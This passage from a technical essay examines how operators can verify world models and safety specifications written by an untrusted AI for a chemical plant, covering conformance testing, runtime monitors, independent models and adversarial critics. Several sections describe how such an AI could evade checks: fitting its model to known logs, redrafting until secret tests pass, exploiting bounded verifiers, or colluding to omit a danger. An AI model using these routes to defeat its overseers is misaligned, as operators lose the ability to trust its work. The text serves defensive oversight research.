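| Simulation conformance | Every sequence of outputs together with the internal states behind it | Also claims about the internal states |

A variation on their pendulum example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model allows a pendulum to be left or right of centre at each of two measurements, but never to cross from one side to the other. If the real pendulum sometimes crosses, the model still has reachset conformance, because it allows both positions at both times. But a proof that the pendulum never crosses would be wrong about the real one, and only comparing whole sequences would reveal this.

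According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), reachset conformance is necessary and sufficient for carrying over claims about dangerous outputs from a model to the real system, but a finite set of measurements can check it without proving it.

Lützow and colleagues also build conformant models from data. They start with an ordinary model that makes a single prediction, such as a tank level calculated from the flow. Their method then finds the smallest allowances for the starting state, the inputs and the remaining error that together cover every measured run. Each prediction becomes a range, which a program like PatchWorld's does not provide. The original equations stay readable because all the unexplained behaviour goes into the allowances. On two simulated systems and an industrial robot, the resulting models covered new runs more reliably than models from simpler methods,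 with ranges about as narrow or narrower. The method also bounds the probability that a model fails to cover a new run, provided the new run arises in the same way as the measured ones.

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) develops a way to test the parts of a system separately and combine the results into a conformant model of the whole. But these models describe what can happen without describing how often it happens. If each of two valves can fail, the combined model has to allow both to fail together, so tests of the parts don't support the claim that the failures are independent.

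### How many tests the two valves need

In the AI's model, the probability that both valves fail is 0.000001, but their shared air supply makes it about 0.000051. Suppose technicians test one valve on Mondays and the other on Thursdays. If the air supply is down on a Monday, they record one more failure of the first valve. These tests never reveal the common cause, because nobody tests the other valve at the same time.

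The technicians therefore have to signal both valves at once and record both results. Let p be the probability that both fail on one of these joint demands. If p stays the same and the demands are independent of one another, then

P(no double failure in n demands) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.000051 and n = 10,000, this comes to 0.60, so 10,000 joint demands have only about a 40% chance of revealing a double failure. For a 95% chance, n has to satisfy

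(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

or about 59,000 demands.

The operators could instead ignore the model and try to show directly that the rate is below the limit of 0.000002. By the same formula, with p = 0.000002, they would need about 1.5 million demands in a row without a double failure. If the rate were 0.000002 or more, a run that long would occur at most 5% of the time.

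| Aim | Joint demands | Time at one demand a day |
|---|---|---|
| A 40% chance of seeing a double failure | 10,000 | 27 years |
| A 95% chance of seeing a double failure | 59,000 | 160 years |
| Direct evidence that the rate is below 0.000002 | 1.5 million, with no double failure | 4,100 years |

Even good valves would usually fail the last test. If the AI's model were right and the rate of double failures were 0.000001 per demand, the valves would have only a 22% chance of getting through 1.5 million demands without one.

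A double failure would make the AI's model less credible, but it would not strictly refute it the way 6 degrees refutes the pump model, because the AI's model allows one double failure in a million demands. If an operator initially assigns a 1% probability to the shared cause and 99% to independence, then after 10,000 joint demands without a double failure, the probability of the shared cause falls to about 0.6%. If at least one double failure occurs, it rises to about 29%, and investigating the failure could lead the technicians to the compressor.

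The proof assumes that the two valves fail independently, so the operators should look for ways to make both fail together. A technician who switches off the compressor and signals the valves can find the problem in one trial instead of waiting through 59,000 demands. Someone who hadn't thought of the compressor could still find it by switching off the plant's components one at a time and signalling the valves after each. For a plant with 40 components, that takes 40 trials, plus another 780 to test every pair. These trials can show that a common cause exists but not how often it occurs, and they miss causes that aren't on the list of components, such as a cold night that freezes both valves.

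### Changed conditions and known tests

The formula assumes that p stays the same, but an AI's plan may change it. If a new filling schedule closes the valves ten times as often, they will wear out faster than they did in the old records. Data on summer demand is also weak evidence about a plan that runs in January. The operators need data from the conditions the plan would create, but they may have very little of it before they try the plan.

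If an AI has read the operators' logs, it can write a world model that matches every record but is wrong elsewhere, so perfect agreement with those logs is no evidence that the model is right elsewhere. The same problem arises when an AI writes a specification after seeing its test cases.

Secret tests chosen at random make agreement informative again. Suppose the model is wrong in 1% of the situations the operators draw tests from. The chance that k tests all miss the fault is 0.99ᵏ, so 299 tests have a 95% chance of catching it. This is the valve formula with a larger p, and it has the same weakness, since secrecy and randomness don't help much with a fault that shows up once in 20,000 demands.

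Keeping the tests secret also becomes less effective with repeated attempts, because an AI that learns only whether its model passed can still redraft the model and try again. If each faulty draft has a 5% chance of passing a fresh set of tests, there is about an even chance that at least one of 14 drafts will pass. Using 561 tests per draft instead of 299 keeps that chance below 5%, but no fixed number of tests is enough for an AI with unlimited attempts. The safest records to test on are ones that don't exist yet, so the operators could freeze the model's text and compare it with next month's data.

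### An argument that bounded tests can always be evaded

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) bases an impossibility theorem on the problem of known tests. The theorem concerns a verifier that checks an AI system repeatedly as the system changes. At each stage t, the verifier examines the system's behavior on a finite set of inputs, O(t), and approves any system that behaves correctly on all of them. The theorem states that for every such verifier, there is a series of systems that the verifier approves at every stage, though none of them is safe.

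In this construction, the system at stage t gives an acceptable output for every input in O(t), the finite set of inputs the verifier has examined, and an unacceptable output for every other input. Since there are infinitely many possible inputs, some always remain unexamined.

This reasoning is sound for the verifiers it describes, but it doesn't cover most of the methods a careful developer would use. The builder of the evading system must know O(t) in advance. If the verifier drew its inputs at random from a wide range after the system was final, a system that misbehaved on nearly all of them would fail almost immediately. A system that misbehaved on very few could still pass, so random tests can bound how often a system goes wrong but can't show that it never does.

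The theorem also assumes that the verifier examines only a system's behaviour. A verifier can instead read a program and check a proof about it. Gumbau Mezquita overlooks such verifiers in arguing that any verifier that finishes in finite time has to inspect a bounded part of a system's behaviour. No finite set of tests can establish that n² + n is even for every whole number n, but a short proof can, because n² + n equals n(n + 1) and one of n and n + 1 is always even. The paper lists proof-carrying code, which relies on such proofs, among the ways to contain an AI, although this method would refuse safe actions whose proofs would be too long.

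The construction also fails if the set of inputs is finite and the verifier can try them all, although this may take impossibly long. The theorem shows only that some evading system exists, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that whether a particular system behaves this way is an empirical question.

A related theorem in the paper is that no algorithm can determine, for every AI system that modifies itself, whether a safety property will hold after the next modification. Developers can still refuse any modification that lacks its own proof, but they will then refuse some safe ones.

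The argument is more relevant to world models than to proofs about programs. A chemical plant's surroundings have no source code to inspect, so people who test a world model have only a finite sample of behaviour. An AI that knows the sample can fit its model to that sample, just as the evading system fits its answers to O(t). But the operators can keep the sample secret, and they want a low probability of harm rather than certainty of safety.

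### Learned models with measured error

Some recent work on robots estimates how wrong a learned world model is and plans around the error. The robot in Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, sees the world only through camera images. The method works roughly as follows:

1. A neural network learns to predict the next image, in compressed form, from recent images and the robot's action.
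2. The researchers run the network on transitions that they kept out of its training, and score each error.
3. They sort the n scores and choose one near the top as the error limit.
4. The planner looks for actions that remain safe for every error within the limit.

The technique for choosing the limit is called conformal prediction. To keep the chance of exceeding the limit below α over a plan of H steps, the researchers take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α/H), rounded up. If that position is greater than n, the limit is infinite and the planner can guarantee nothing. A finite limit therefore requires

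n ≥ H/α − 1

A guarantee with a 5% risk over 20 steps requires 399 held-out transitions, and one with a risk of 0.000002 over the same number of steps requires almost 10 million. With too little data, the method gives no guarantee rather than a false one, which is useful in a safety method.

Nath and colleagues report better safety than earlier planners in tasks that include moving soft objects. Their guarantee assumes that errors during operation resemble the held-out errors, but a planner can make this assumption false by choosing unusual actions. To address this, they keep the planner within a region that resembles the held-out data and collect that data from randomised runs. Delgrange points out that current estimates of a learned model's error often assume a fixed source of data or a fully explored environment, and that neither assumption holds once the agent changes what it does.

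*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) combines similar error limits with a calculation of every state the system could reach. This bounds the probability of entering an unsafe state, allowing for an uncertain starting point and a limited sample. Both methods give probabilities across many cases, so they don't show how far any one prediction might be wrong. Older linear models, which engineers derived by simplifying known physics, came with a limit on the error of each prediction. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) finds no accepted way to set such a limit for a neural network.

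Other methods adjust to errors during operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) guarantees that a calculated safety bound will be wrong in at most a chosen share of steps over a long run. If that share is 1%, the method allows about 100 errors in 10,000 steps, and all of them could occur in the same emergency. *When World Models Lie* (2026) makes a robot more cautious when its predictions have been poor. The method improved safety in simulation and on hardware, but it reacts only after errors appear and has no formal guarantee.

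### Checking the model while the system runs

A test before operation can't establish that the model will fit the plant tonight. A runtime monitor compares the two as the plant runs, and Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, show how to derive the comparison from the safety proof. Their example is also a tank with two valves, but one lets water in and the other lets it out. A controller measures the level x, chooses a net inflow f, and chooses again within T seconds. The model allows an outflow of up to one unit, and any inflow that cannot raise the water above the maximum level m before the next choice:

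−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T

The method then has four steps:

1. Engineers prove that every run of the model keeps the level between 0 and m.
2. A theorem prover turns the model into a condition on two successive measurements. If the level changes from x to x′ in t seconds, the condition is that f obeys the limits above, x′ = x + f·t, neither level is below zero, and t is between 0 and T.
3. During operation, the monitor puts the measured values into this condition at each step.
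4. If the condition holds, the safety proof covers that step. If it fails, a simpler controller that engineers verified in advance takes over and, for instance, drains the tank.

The theorem prover also proves that the condition is correct. The condition for the tank contains 58 arithmetic, comparison and logical operations, few enough for a person to read. Real measurements never match x + f·t exactly, so engineers add allowances for sensor error, clock drift and disturbances in the flow. Frequent alarms suggest that the model needs revision.

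A simpler alarm, triggered when the level passes m, would go off only once the tank was overflowing. Even the condition in step 2 tests a step that has already happened. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add two monitors. One checks each of the controller's choices before it takes effect, and the other calculates whether a disturbance of limited size could make the system unsafe before the next check.

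In the simulation, the controller ran every two seconds. After four seconds it chose too large an inflow, which a monitor blocked. An unmodelled inflow of 0.05 units a second began at 12 seconds, and another monitor detected it at 14. The backup kept the tank safe because the disturbance was small, but it could have acted too late if the tank had been fuller. With the level at 0.5 and the maximum at 1, the model permits an inflow of 0.25 units a second, which would fill the tank exactly to the maximum in two seconds. The extra 0.05 a second would raise the level to 1.1 before the next check. A monitor that allowed for this disturbance would reduce the permitted inflow to 0.2, but somebody has to supply the figure of 0.05, which becomes another premise.

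The switch to a backup comes from an older design called the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers on dangerous equipment. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it combines a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers have to design the switching rule for each system, but ModelPlex derives such a rule from the proof. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes using ModelPlex to enclose an AI that learns by trial and error. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs to the code that runs on a robot, which left the monitors to check whether the physical environment fits the model.

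*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses measurements to make an overcautious model more permissive. In one example, a train has to stop before a certain point, but nobody knows exactly how strongly it responds to its brakes. A train at speed v that slows at a rate of at least b stops within v²/2b. At 20 metres per second, a guaranteed rate of 0.5 metres per second squared means leaving 400 metres. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8, 250 metres is enough. The proof covers every rate within the current bounds, so the bounds can tighten without a new proof. Experts still have to choose the form of the equation. If an untrusted AI chose it instead, the measurements could produce narrow bounds on the wrong quantity.

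### When the alarm comes too late

A backup controller prevents an accident only if there is time for it to work:

time to detect + time to switch + time to recover < time until harm

Suppose the water is 20 centimetres below the rim and rising by one centimetre a minute. If the monitor checks every two minutes and a worker needs ten minutes to reach and close a manual valve, there are eight minutes to spare. If the water is only 10 centimetres below the rim, the tank overflows before the worker can close the valve. For an irreversible action, such as releasing an organism into the wild, recovery may be impossible.

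Engineers can improve the odds of recovery by switching to the backup controller earlier. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes monitors that calculate where the system could go next, fast enough to guide the switch. The advanced controller can run only while the backup could still recover, so it will rarely run if engineers can prove recovery from only a few states. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarge the set of recoverable states by choosing among several backup controllers according to the conditions. Their design stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

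The backup also has to survive whatever disabled the main system. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that redundant copies remain vulnerable to shared faults, so Simplex uses a different kind of controller as the backup. For the tank with two valves, the backup could be a drain that opens without compressed air.

False probabilities are especially hard for a monitor to detect. The AI's two-valve model allows both valves to fail, but only once in a million demands. A monitor that checks only whether the model allows each step will raise no alarm when both valves fail and the tank overflows. A monitor that counted double failures could show that this rate is wrong, but it would need as many demands as the tests did.

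A pressure gauge on the air line could warn the operators as soon as the compressor stopped, perhaps hours before anyone needed the valves. But the AI's model has no variable for air pressure, so no monitor derived from that model would include the gauge.

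## Building world models independently and comparing them

Another author describing the same plant might include the compressor that the AI's two-valve model leaves out, and the operators could then check the plant where the two models differ. Engineers have long used a similar method for software, called *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output that the majority produce. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes, but experiments show that they often make the same ones.

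### One brief and several models

For world models, the procedure could go as follows:

1. The operators write a brief that names the plant, the quantities in the safety specification and the available records, without suggesting how to model anything.
2. Several teams or AI systems each write a model from the brief, without contact.
3. Software searches for cases where the models disagree about whether the specification holds.
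4. Engineers investigate each disagreement at the plant, and the authors correct any model that was wrong.
5. The verifier has to prove that the AI's proposal is safe in every model.

Step 5 is stricter than a majority vote because any one model can rule out a schedule. Suppose the valve failures are independent in two of three models, which put the probability of a double failure at 0.000001, while the third model includes the air supply and puts it at 0.000051. A majority vote would approve the filling schedule, but Step 5 would reject it. However, a model that overestimates the risk can also rule out a good schedule, and each added model makes this more likely.

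Some early safety systems treated disagreement between programs as a reason to stop. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results.

A proof in each of two models covers every behaviour that at least one of them allows, but it can miss accidents that combine behaviours from both. Suppose Anna's model is wrong about the pump and Ben's is wrong about the valves. A real accident might start with a pump surge that only Ben's model allows and continue with a double valve failure that only Anna's allows. Neither model contains the whole sequence, so the tank could overflow even if both proofs are valid. A *cautious union* includes such sequences by allowing, at each step, whatever either model allows. The added sequences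 also make it harder to prove anything about the union.

### Searching for a case that separates two models

Two models of a plant will differ in thousands of ways that have nothing to do with safety. The software can skip most of these by searching only for differences that affect the specification. For a proposed plan a, it looks for a history h such that

h ∈ M_Anna(a), h ∉ M_Ben(a) and h ∉ S

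In words, Anna's model allows h, Ben's rules it out, and h violates the specification. The software then repeats the search with the two models swapped. If the models assign probabilities, the software instead looks for a plan whose risk is below the limit in one model and above it in the other.

A successful search produces a scenario that engineers can investigate, such as "the compressor stops, neither valve closes, the tank overflows". PICK and TiCoder also look for examples that distinguish between candidates, but the same AI may have written all of their candidates.

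The two models need some shared vocabulary, or the software can't match "level" in one to "depth" in the other. If only one model has a variable for air pressure, the software can still compare what they imply for the variables they share. The brief has to define the shared variables, so a mistake in the brief can affect every model.

Knight and Leveson mention an early precedent by Ramamoorthy and colleagues, who had two specifications written independently in a formal language. They checked mathematically whether the two were consistent, and found and repaired faults in the specifications before anyone wrote the programs.

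### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

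Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

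The shared faults were subtle. One condition depends on whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, but it has to accept both 0 and 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. About half of all the faults they found involved two or more programs.

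### Criticisms of the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment would have given a different result with a more rigorous process. Knight and Leveson answer them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The average program failed on only 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than in any of the critics' own experiments with a reported failure rate. This counts against their criticism that the programming was casual and the testing inadequate. The students had also done their own testing before their programs took the 200 tests, which were only an entry requirement.

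Another objection was that the task was too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was 6 pages long, while the one in a later UCLA experiment was 64. Knight and Leveson reply that theirs was short because they deliberately left out advice about algorithms. The UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which gave its programmers less freedom to differ.

The critics also pointed out that the UCLA team had found only one pair of identical faults among 82. This doesn't show that the programs failed independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA team had not tested for independence. A NASA-led group did test for it, using 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected independence.

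Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their experiment was limited to students, small programs and a single problem. They did not conclude that having several versions is useless. In their data, groups of three programs that decided by majority failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, about a seventeenth of the rate for single programs. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

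### Why separate authors share faults

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how authors who never communicate can still fail together. The reason is that some cases are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen author gets case x wrong. Two authors who work separately both get that case wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all cases, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

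P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second step follows from the definition of variance. A calculation that assumed independence would omit the variance and give (E[θ])², the square of the average error rate. Because variance is never negative, that calculation underestimates the risk unless every case is equally hard.

Suppose a plant has equal numbers of subtle and obvious hazards. An author misses a subtle hazard with probability 0.38 and an obvious one with probability 0.02, so the average is 0.20. Two authors both miss a randomly chosen hazard with probability

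(0.38² + 0.02²) / 2 ≈ 0.072

Independence would give 0.20² = 0.04. The missing 0.032 is the variance. The error grows quickly as more authors join:

| Authors | Probability that all miss the hazard, assuming independence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.00003 |

If there are also some hazards that nobody would think of, extra authors don't help with those at all.

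Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends an earlier model of redundant hardware to show that the same formula applies to equipment. In the two-valve example, suppose the air supply is down on one demand in 20,000, making both valves certain to fail, and that each valve otherwise fails with probability 0.00095. Each valve's average failure probability is still 0.001, but the average of the squared probabilities is about 0.000051, the true rate of double failures calculated earlier. The AI's model gave 0.000001 because it left out the variance.

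### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), extended the theory to authors who use different methods. One team might build its model from the plant's piping diagrams and another from incident reports. Each method then has its own error probability for every case, θ_A and θ_B, and

P(both wrong) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

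Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose the team with the diagrams misses pipework hazards with probability 0.02 and weather hazards with probability 0.38, while the team with the incident reports has these figures reversed. If the two types of hazard are equally common, the probability that both teams miss the same hazard is 0.02 × 0.38 = 0.0076, less than a fifth of the 0.04 that independence would give.

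Littlewood and colleagues warn that nobody can currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. A weaker but more dependable result is that, if two methods give equally good results when each is paired with itself, two authors who use different methods will on average do at least as well as two who share one. This follows because the product of two numbers is never greater than the average of their squares.

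Having one team use a different method can still do harm if that method is much worse. If the team with the incident reports missed 90% of weather hazards and 30% of pipework hazards, both teams would miss a hazard with probability 0.174, compared with 0.072 if both teams used the diagrams.

### How far language models share errors

The easiest way for operators to get several world models is to ask several AI systems, but these systems learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

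Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected by chance between independent models of the same accuracy. They found that models used to grade answers give higher grades to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. An AI choosing between two world models might likewise choose the one whose mistakes resemble its own.

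Some of this convergence may come from wrong answer keys, since two models that correctly answer a mislabelled question would seem to share a mistake. But models also share errors when they estimate quantities or predict events, which is closer to what a world model does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

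A correlation this high makes extra opinions nearly worthless for estimating a number. If N estimates are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation r, averaging them is as good as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured r = 0.591 between different small models, so 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Even a million would be worth less than 1.7. Operators who averaged the valve failure rates suggested by 30 such models would therefore gain little over asking one or two. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) summarises a similar result for panels of models that grade answers.

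Comparing models is more useful than averaging them or letting them vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Whenever one model is right and another is wrong, they disagree, so investigating every disagreement could have caught nearly all the errors. That would take a lot of work, because the models would also disagree on many questions that the majority got right.

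*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this if a few questions are hard for every model. The models may still have given different wrong answers to some of these questions, which a comparison would reveal.

Choosing the right pair of models could help. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of eight models was 0.90 across 62 tasks, but only 0.12 for Claude and Gemini. In the forecasting experiment, however, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. Two models can evidently be nearly independent on one set of tasks and not on another, so operators would have to measure the correlation on problems like their own.

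### N-version programming with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the students. They combined five coding tools with 23 language models and had each combination write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those programs had no failures on a million further inputs.

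The other 21 programs often failed on the same inputs. Two or more programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 inputs expected if the failures were independent. Changing the programming language or the coding tool didn't prevent this. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large when the points form a long, flat triangle.

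Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Comparing two programs would also have helped. Of the 777 possible pairs with at least one faulty program, 656 (84%) had at least one input on which only one program failed, so comparing their outputs on that input would have exposed a fault. In the other 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Finding a revealing input at random can take many tries, which is a good reason to use a solver. If a faulty program fails on 400 inputs in a million, it takes about 7,500 random inputs to have a 95% chance of hitting one of them.

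Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve mostly older models on 224 programming problems. They first discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. On their measure of reliability, averaged across problems, the remaining programs scored 0.88 individually, and majority votes of five programs scored 0.91. This improvement was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%.

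Varying the prompts made almost no difference, even when they asked for unconventional solutions. An operator who tells one AI to write five world models "from different perspectives" should therefore not expect the models to be very independent. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. This is a problem for safety models because accidents tend to happen in unusual conditions.

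Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, but Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that more capable models shared more errors. The studies used different tasks and measures, so both findings may be right, and it isn't clear which applies to world models. Researchers have not yet run an equally large experiment in which AI systems model the same physical plant.

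### Expert teams that analysed one plant

Human experts have done something close to this. In the European ASSURANCE project, which finished in the early 2000s, seven teams each analysed the risk of the same ammonia storage facility. They broadly agreed on which accidents would be serious, but gave very different estimates of how often the same accident would happen. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which helped coordinate the project, had run benchmark exercises on nuclear plants in the 1980s, including one on common-cause failures.

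Independently built world models can disagree about how often an accident will happen, which is a problem for probabilistic guarantees because they depend on frequencies as well as on a list of possible accidents. If one team thinks a pipe will rupture once in 100 years and another thinks once in 10,000, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of ten or more. A solver can show that this difference determines whether a plan meets its risk limit, but only data can show which estimate is right, and for rare events the data may take centuries to collect. Until then, the operators can assume the higher frequency, once in 100 years, and accept that the verifier will reject more plans.

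Unlike the close agreement of language models, the spread at least makes the uncertainty visible. A plant manager who commissioned only one of the seven analyses would have seen a single set of figures and might have taken them as settled.

### What agreement and disagreement prove

Two models can disagree without either being false. If a minute of pumping never adds more than 4 degrees, a model with an upper limit of 5 degrees and one with an upper limit of 8 are both correct, though the first is more precise. But two different exact probabilities for the same event can't both be right. In the two-valve example, if one model gives a probability of 0.000001 and the other gives 0.000051, at least one is wrong, although the disagreement doesn't show which.

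Agreement between models can be evidence that they are right, but it isn't proof. Suppose the operators think there is a 10% chance that the valves have a common cause of failure. Suppose also that authors miss such causes at the rates in the earlier example and never invent one. If one author's model contains no common cause, the probability that one exists falls to 2.2%. If a second author's model contains none either, it falls to 0.8%. Wrongly assuming that the two authors' oversights are independent would give 0.4%.

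More authors would lower the probability further, but only to a point. Suppose that all authors would miss the same 3% of common causes, which is the share of questions that all 15 leading language models got wrong. Then no number of agreeing world models could bring the probability below about 0.3%, still more than 1,600 times the limit of two in a million for the valves.

These figures also apply only to unintentional mistakes. Copies of one AI, or different AI systems that collude, could all leave out the same danger on purpose.

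### Where independence can come from

World models are more likely to contain different mistakes if they are based on different evidence. Ten AI systems that read the same maintenance records will all miss that the valves share an air supply if the records don't mention it, however different the systems are. An engineer who follows the air lines from the valves to the compressor will find it. The operators could give one team the piping diagrams and another the incident reports, and have a third inspect the plant. Each team might write a worse model than it would with all the evidence, but an error in one document would no longer affect every model.

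People are another source of diversity, because the errors of human forecasters are much less correlated than those of language models. World models that engineers wrote before the AI existed are also useful, because the AI can't have influenced them, though it may have learned from them. A model that a regulator builds for its own use is useful too. If the operators can use only AI, using systems from different developers is better than giving one system several prompts. Ideally, those systems' errors had a low correlation on similar problems.

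Keeping authors apart can also make some mistakes harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 aircraft because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. For world models, the operators can reduce this problem by separating the authors only until they have all submitted their models. The authors can then investigate together where the models differ, and someone who has never seen the plant can ask why one of them contains a compressor.

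## Competing AI systems as critics of models and specifications

Independently built models expose a mistake only where they differ. Operators can also search for mistakes directly by having a second AI, the critic, attack the world model and specification that the first one wrote. The critic earns a reward if a judge rules that it has shown a defect in either. Nobody has to trust the critic, because every complaint must come with concrete evidence that the judge can check.

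### Rules for a complaint

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules of this kind for comparing AI systems on mathematics too hard for people to grade. Each critique consists of a claim and a witness. The judge has a limited budget for checking the witness and must answer "upheld", "rejected" or "unresolved". Someone who cannot certify a 50-page proof can often check whether one disputed step follows from the step before it.

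Critics can make three types of claim: that an answer is wrong, that the question was ambiguous or contradictory, and that the answer leaves out too much for anyone to check it within the budget. The last type is valuable against an untrusted author. If a world model gives a valve's failure rate without a source, the critic can object without proving the figure false, and the author loses unless it can justify it.

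A panel of AI judges uninvolved in the dispute votes first. If the vote is unanimous, the verdict stands; if not, a person decides. When Marro and colleagues ranked eight language models this way, the rankings stayed much the same after weaker models replaced the human judges. This result is encouraging for the judging, but a ranking can be stable even if the critics overlook many errors.

### Who can check a witness

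| Defect | Example of a witness | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The assumptions contradict each other | A short proof that the level is both above 2 metres and below 1 metre | A machine |
| The specification permits a harmful outcome | A schedule that meets the specification but leaves no water for the fire hoses | A machine confirms that the schedule meets the specification, and a person decides whether the outcome is acceptable |
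| The model forbids a real event | A record of the pump warming by 6 degrees in a minute | A machine confirms that the model forbids it, and a technician verifies the record or repeats the event |
| An assumption is doubtful | A reason to doubt it, and a demonstration that the proof fails without it | An expert |

An expert's opinion is the least reliable of these checks, so a critic should turn a doubt into a test wherever it can. The AI agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) does this for Python code. It reads a module and its documentation, infers properties the functions should have, and runs tests that search for an input that violates those properties. Such an input proves that the code violates the inferred property, but the agent may have inferred the wrong one.

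*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes an attack on a written specification, a scoring rubric for medical answers. The witness is a pair of answers that the rubric and an independent referee, who has never seen the rubric, rank in opposite orders. An AI then proposes new criteria, and the system keeps only those that rank the two answers in the right order. The method favours criteria that require the knowledge the worse answer lacked, because a criterion that forbids a mistake may forbid only one way of phrasing it. Likewise, the tank's specification should require a minimum water level, not just ban the one schedule that the critic found.

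### A critic and the two valves

In the two-valve example, a critic could get from a suspicion to checkable evidence as follows:

1. It finds, by removing assumptions one at a time, that the proof depends on the valves failing independently, so it looks for anything that could disable both.
2. It notices that both valves need compressed air to close, and that the model has no variable for air pressure. At this point it has only a doubt for an expert to weigh.
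3. It asks for the piping diagram, which shows both air lines running to one compressor. It then asks a technician to switch the compressor off and signal the valves, and neither closes.
4. It finds an entry in the maintenance log that says the compressor was down for 26 minutes last year.

The critic needs the log entry because the AI's model does allow both valves to fail together, but only very rarely. If signals to close arrive at random times, the probability that both valves fail is at least the fraction of time the compressor is down. The limit of 0.000002 corresponds to 63 seconds a year, and a 26-minute outage is about 25 times as long. Even if the log covered 20 years and contained no other outage, the average would be 78 seconds a year, still over the limit, though an estimate from a single event is rough.

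The judge therefore has to check a diagram, a trial, a log entry and a division.

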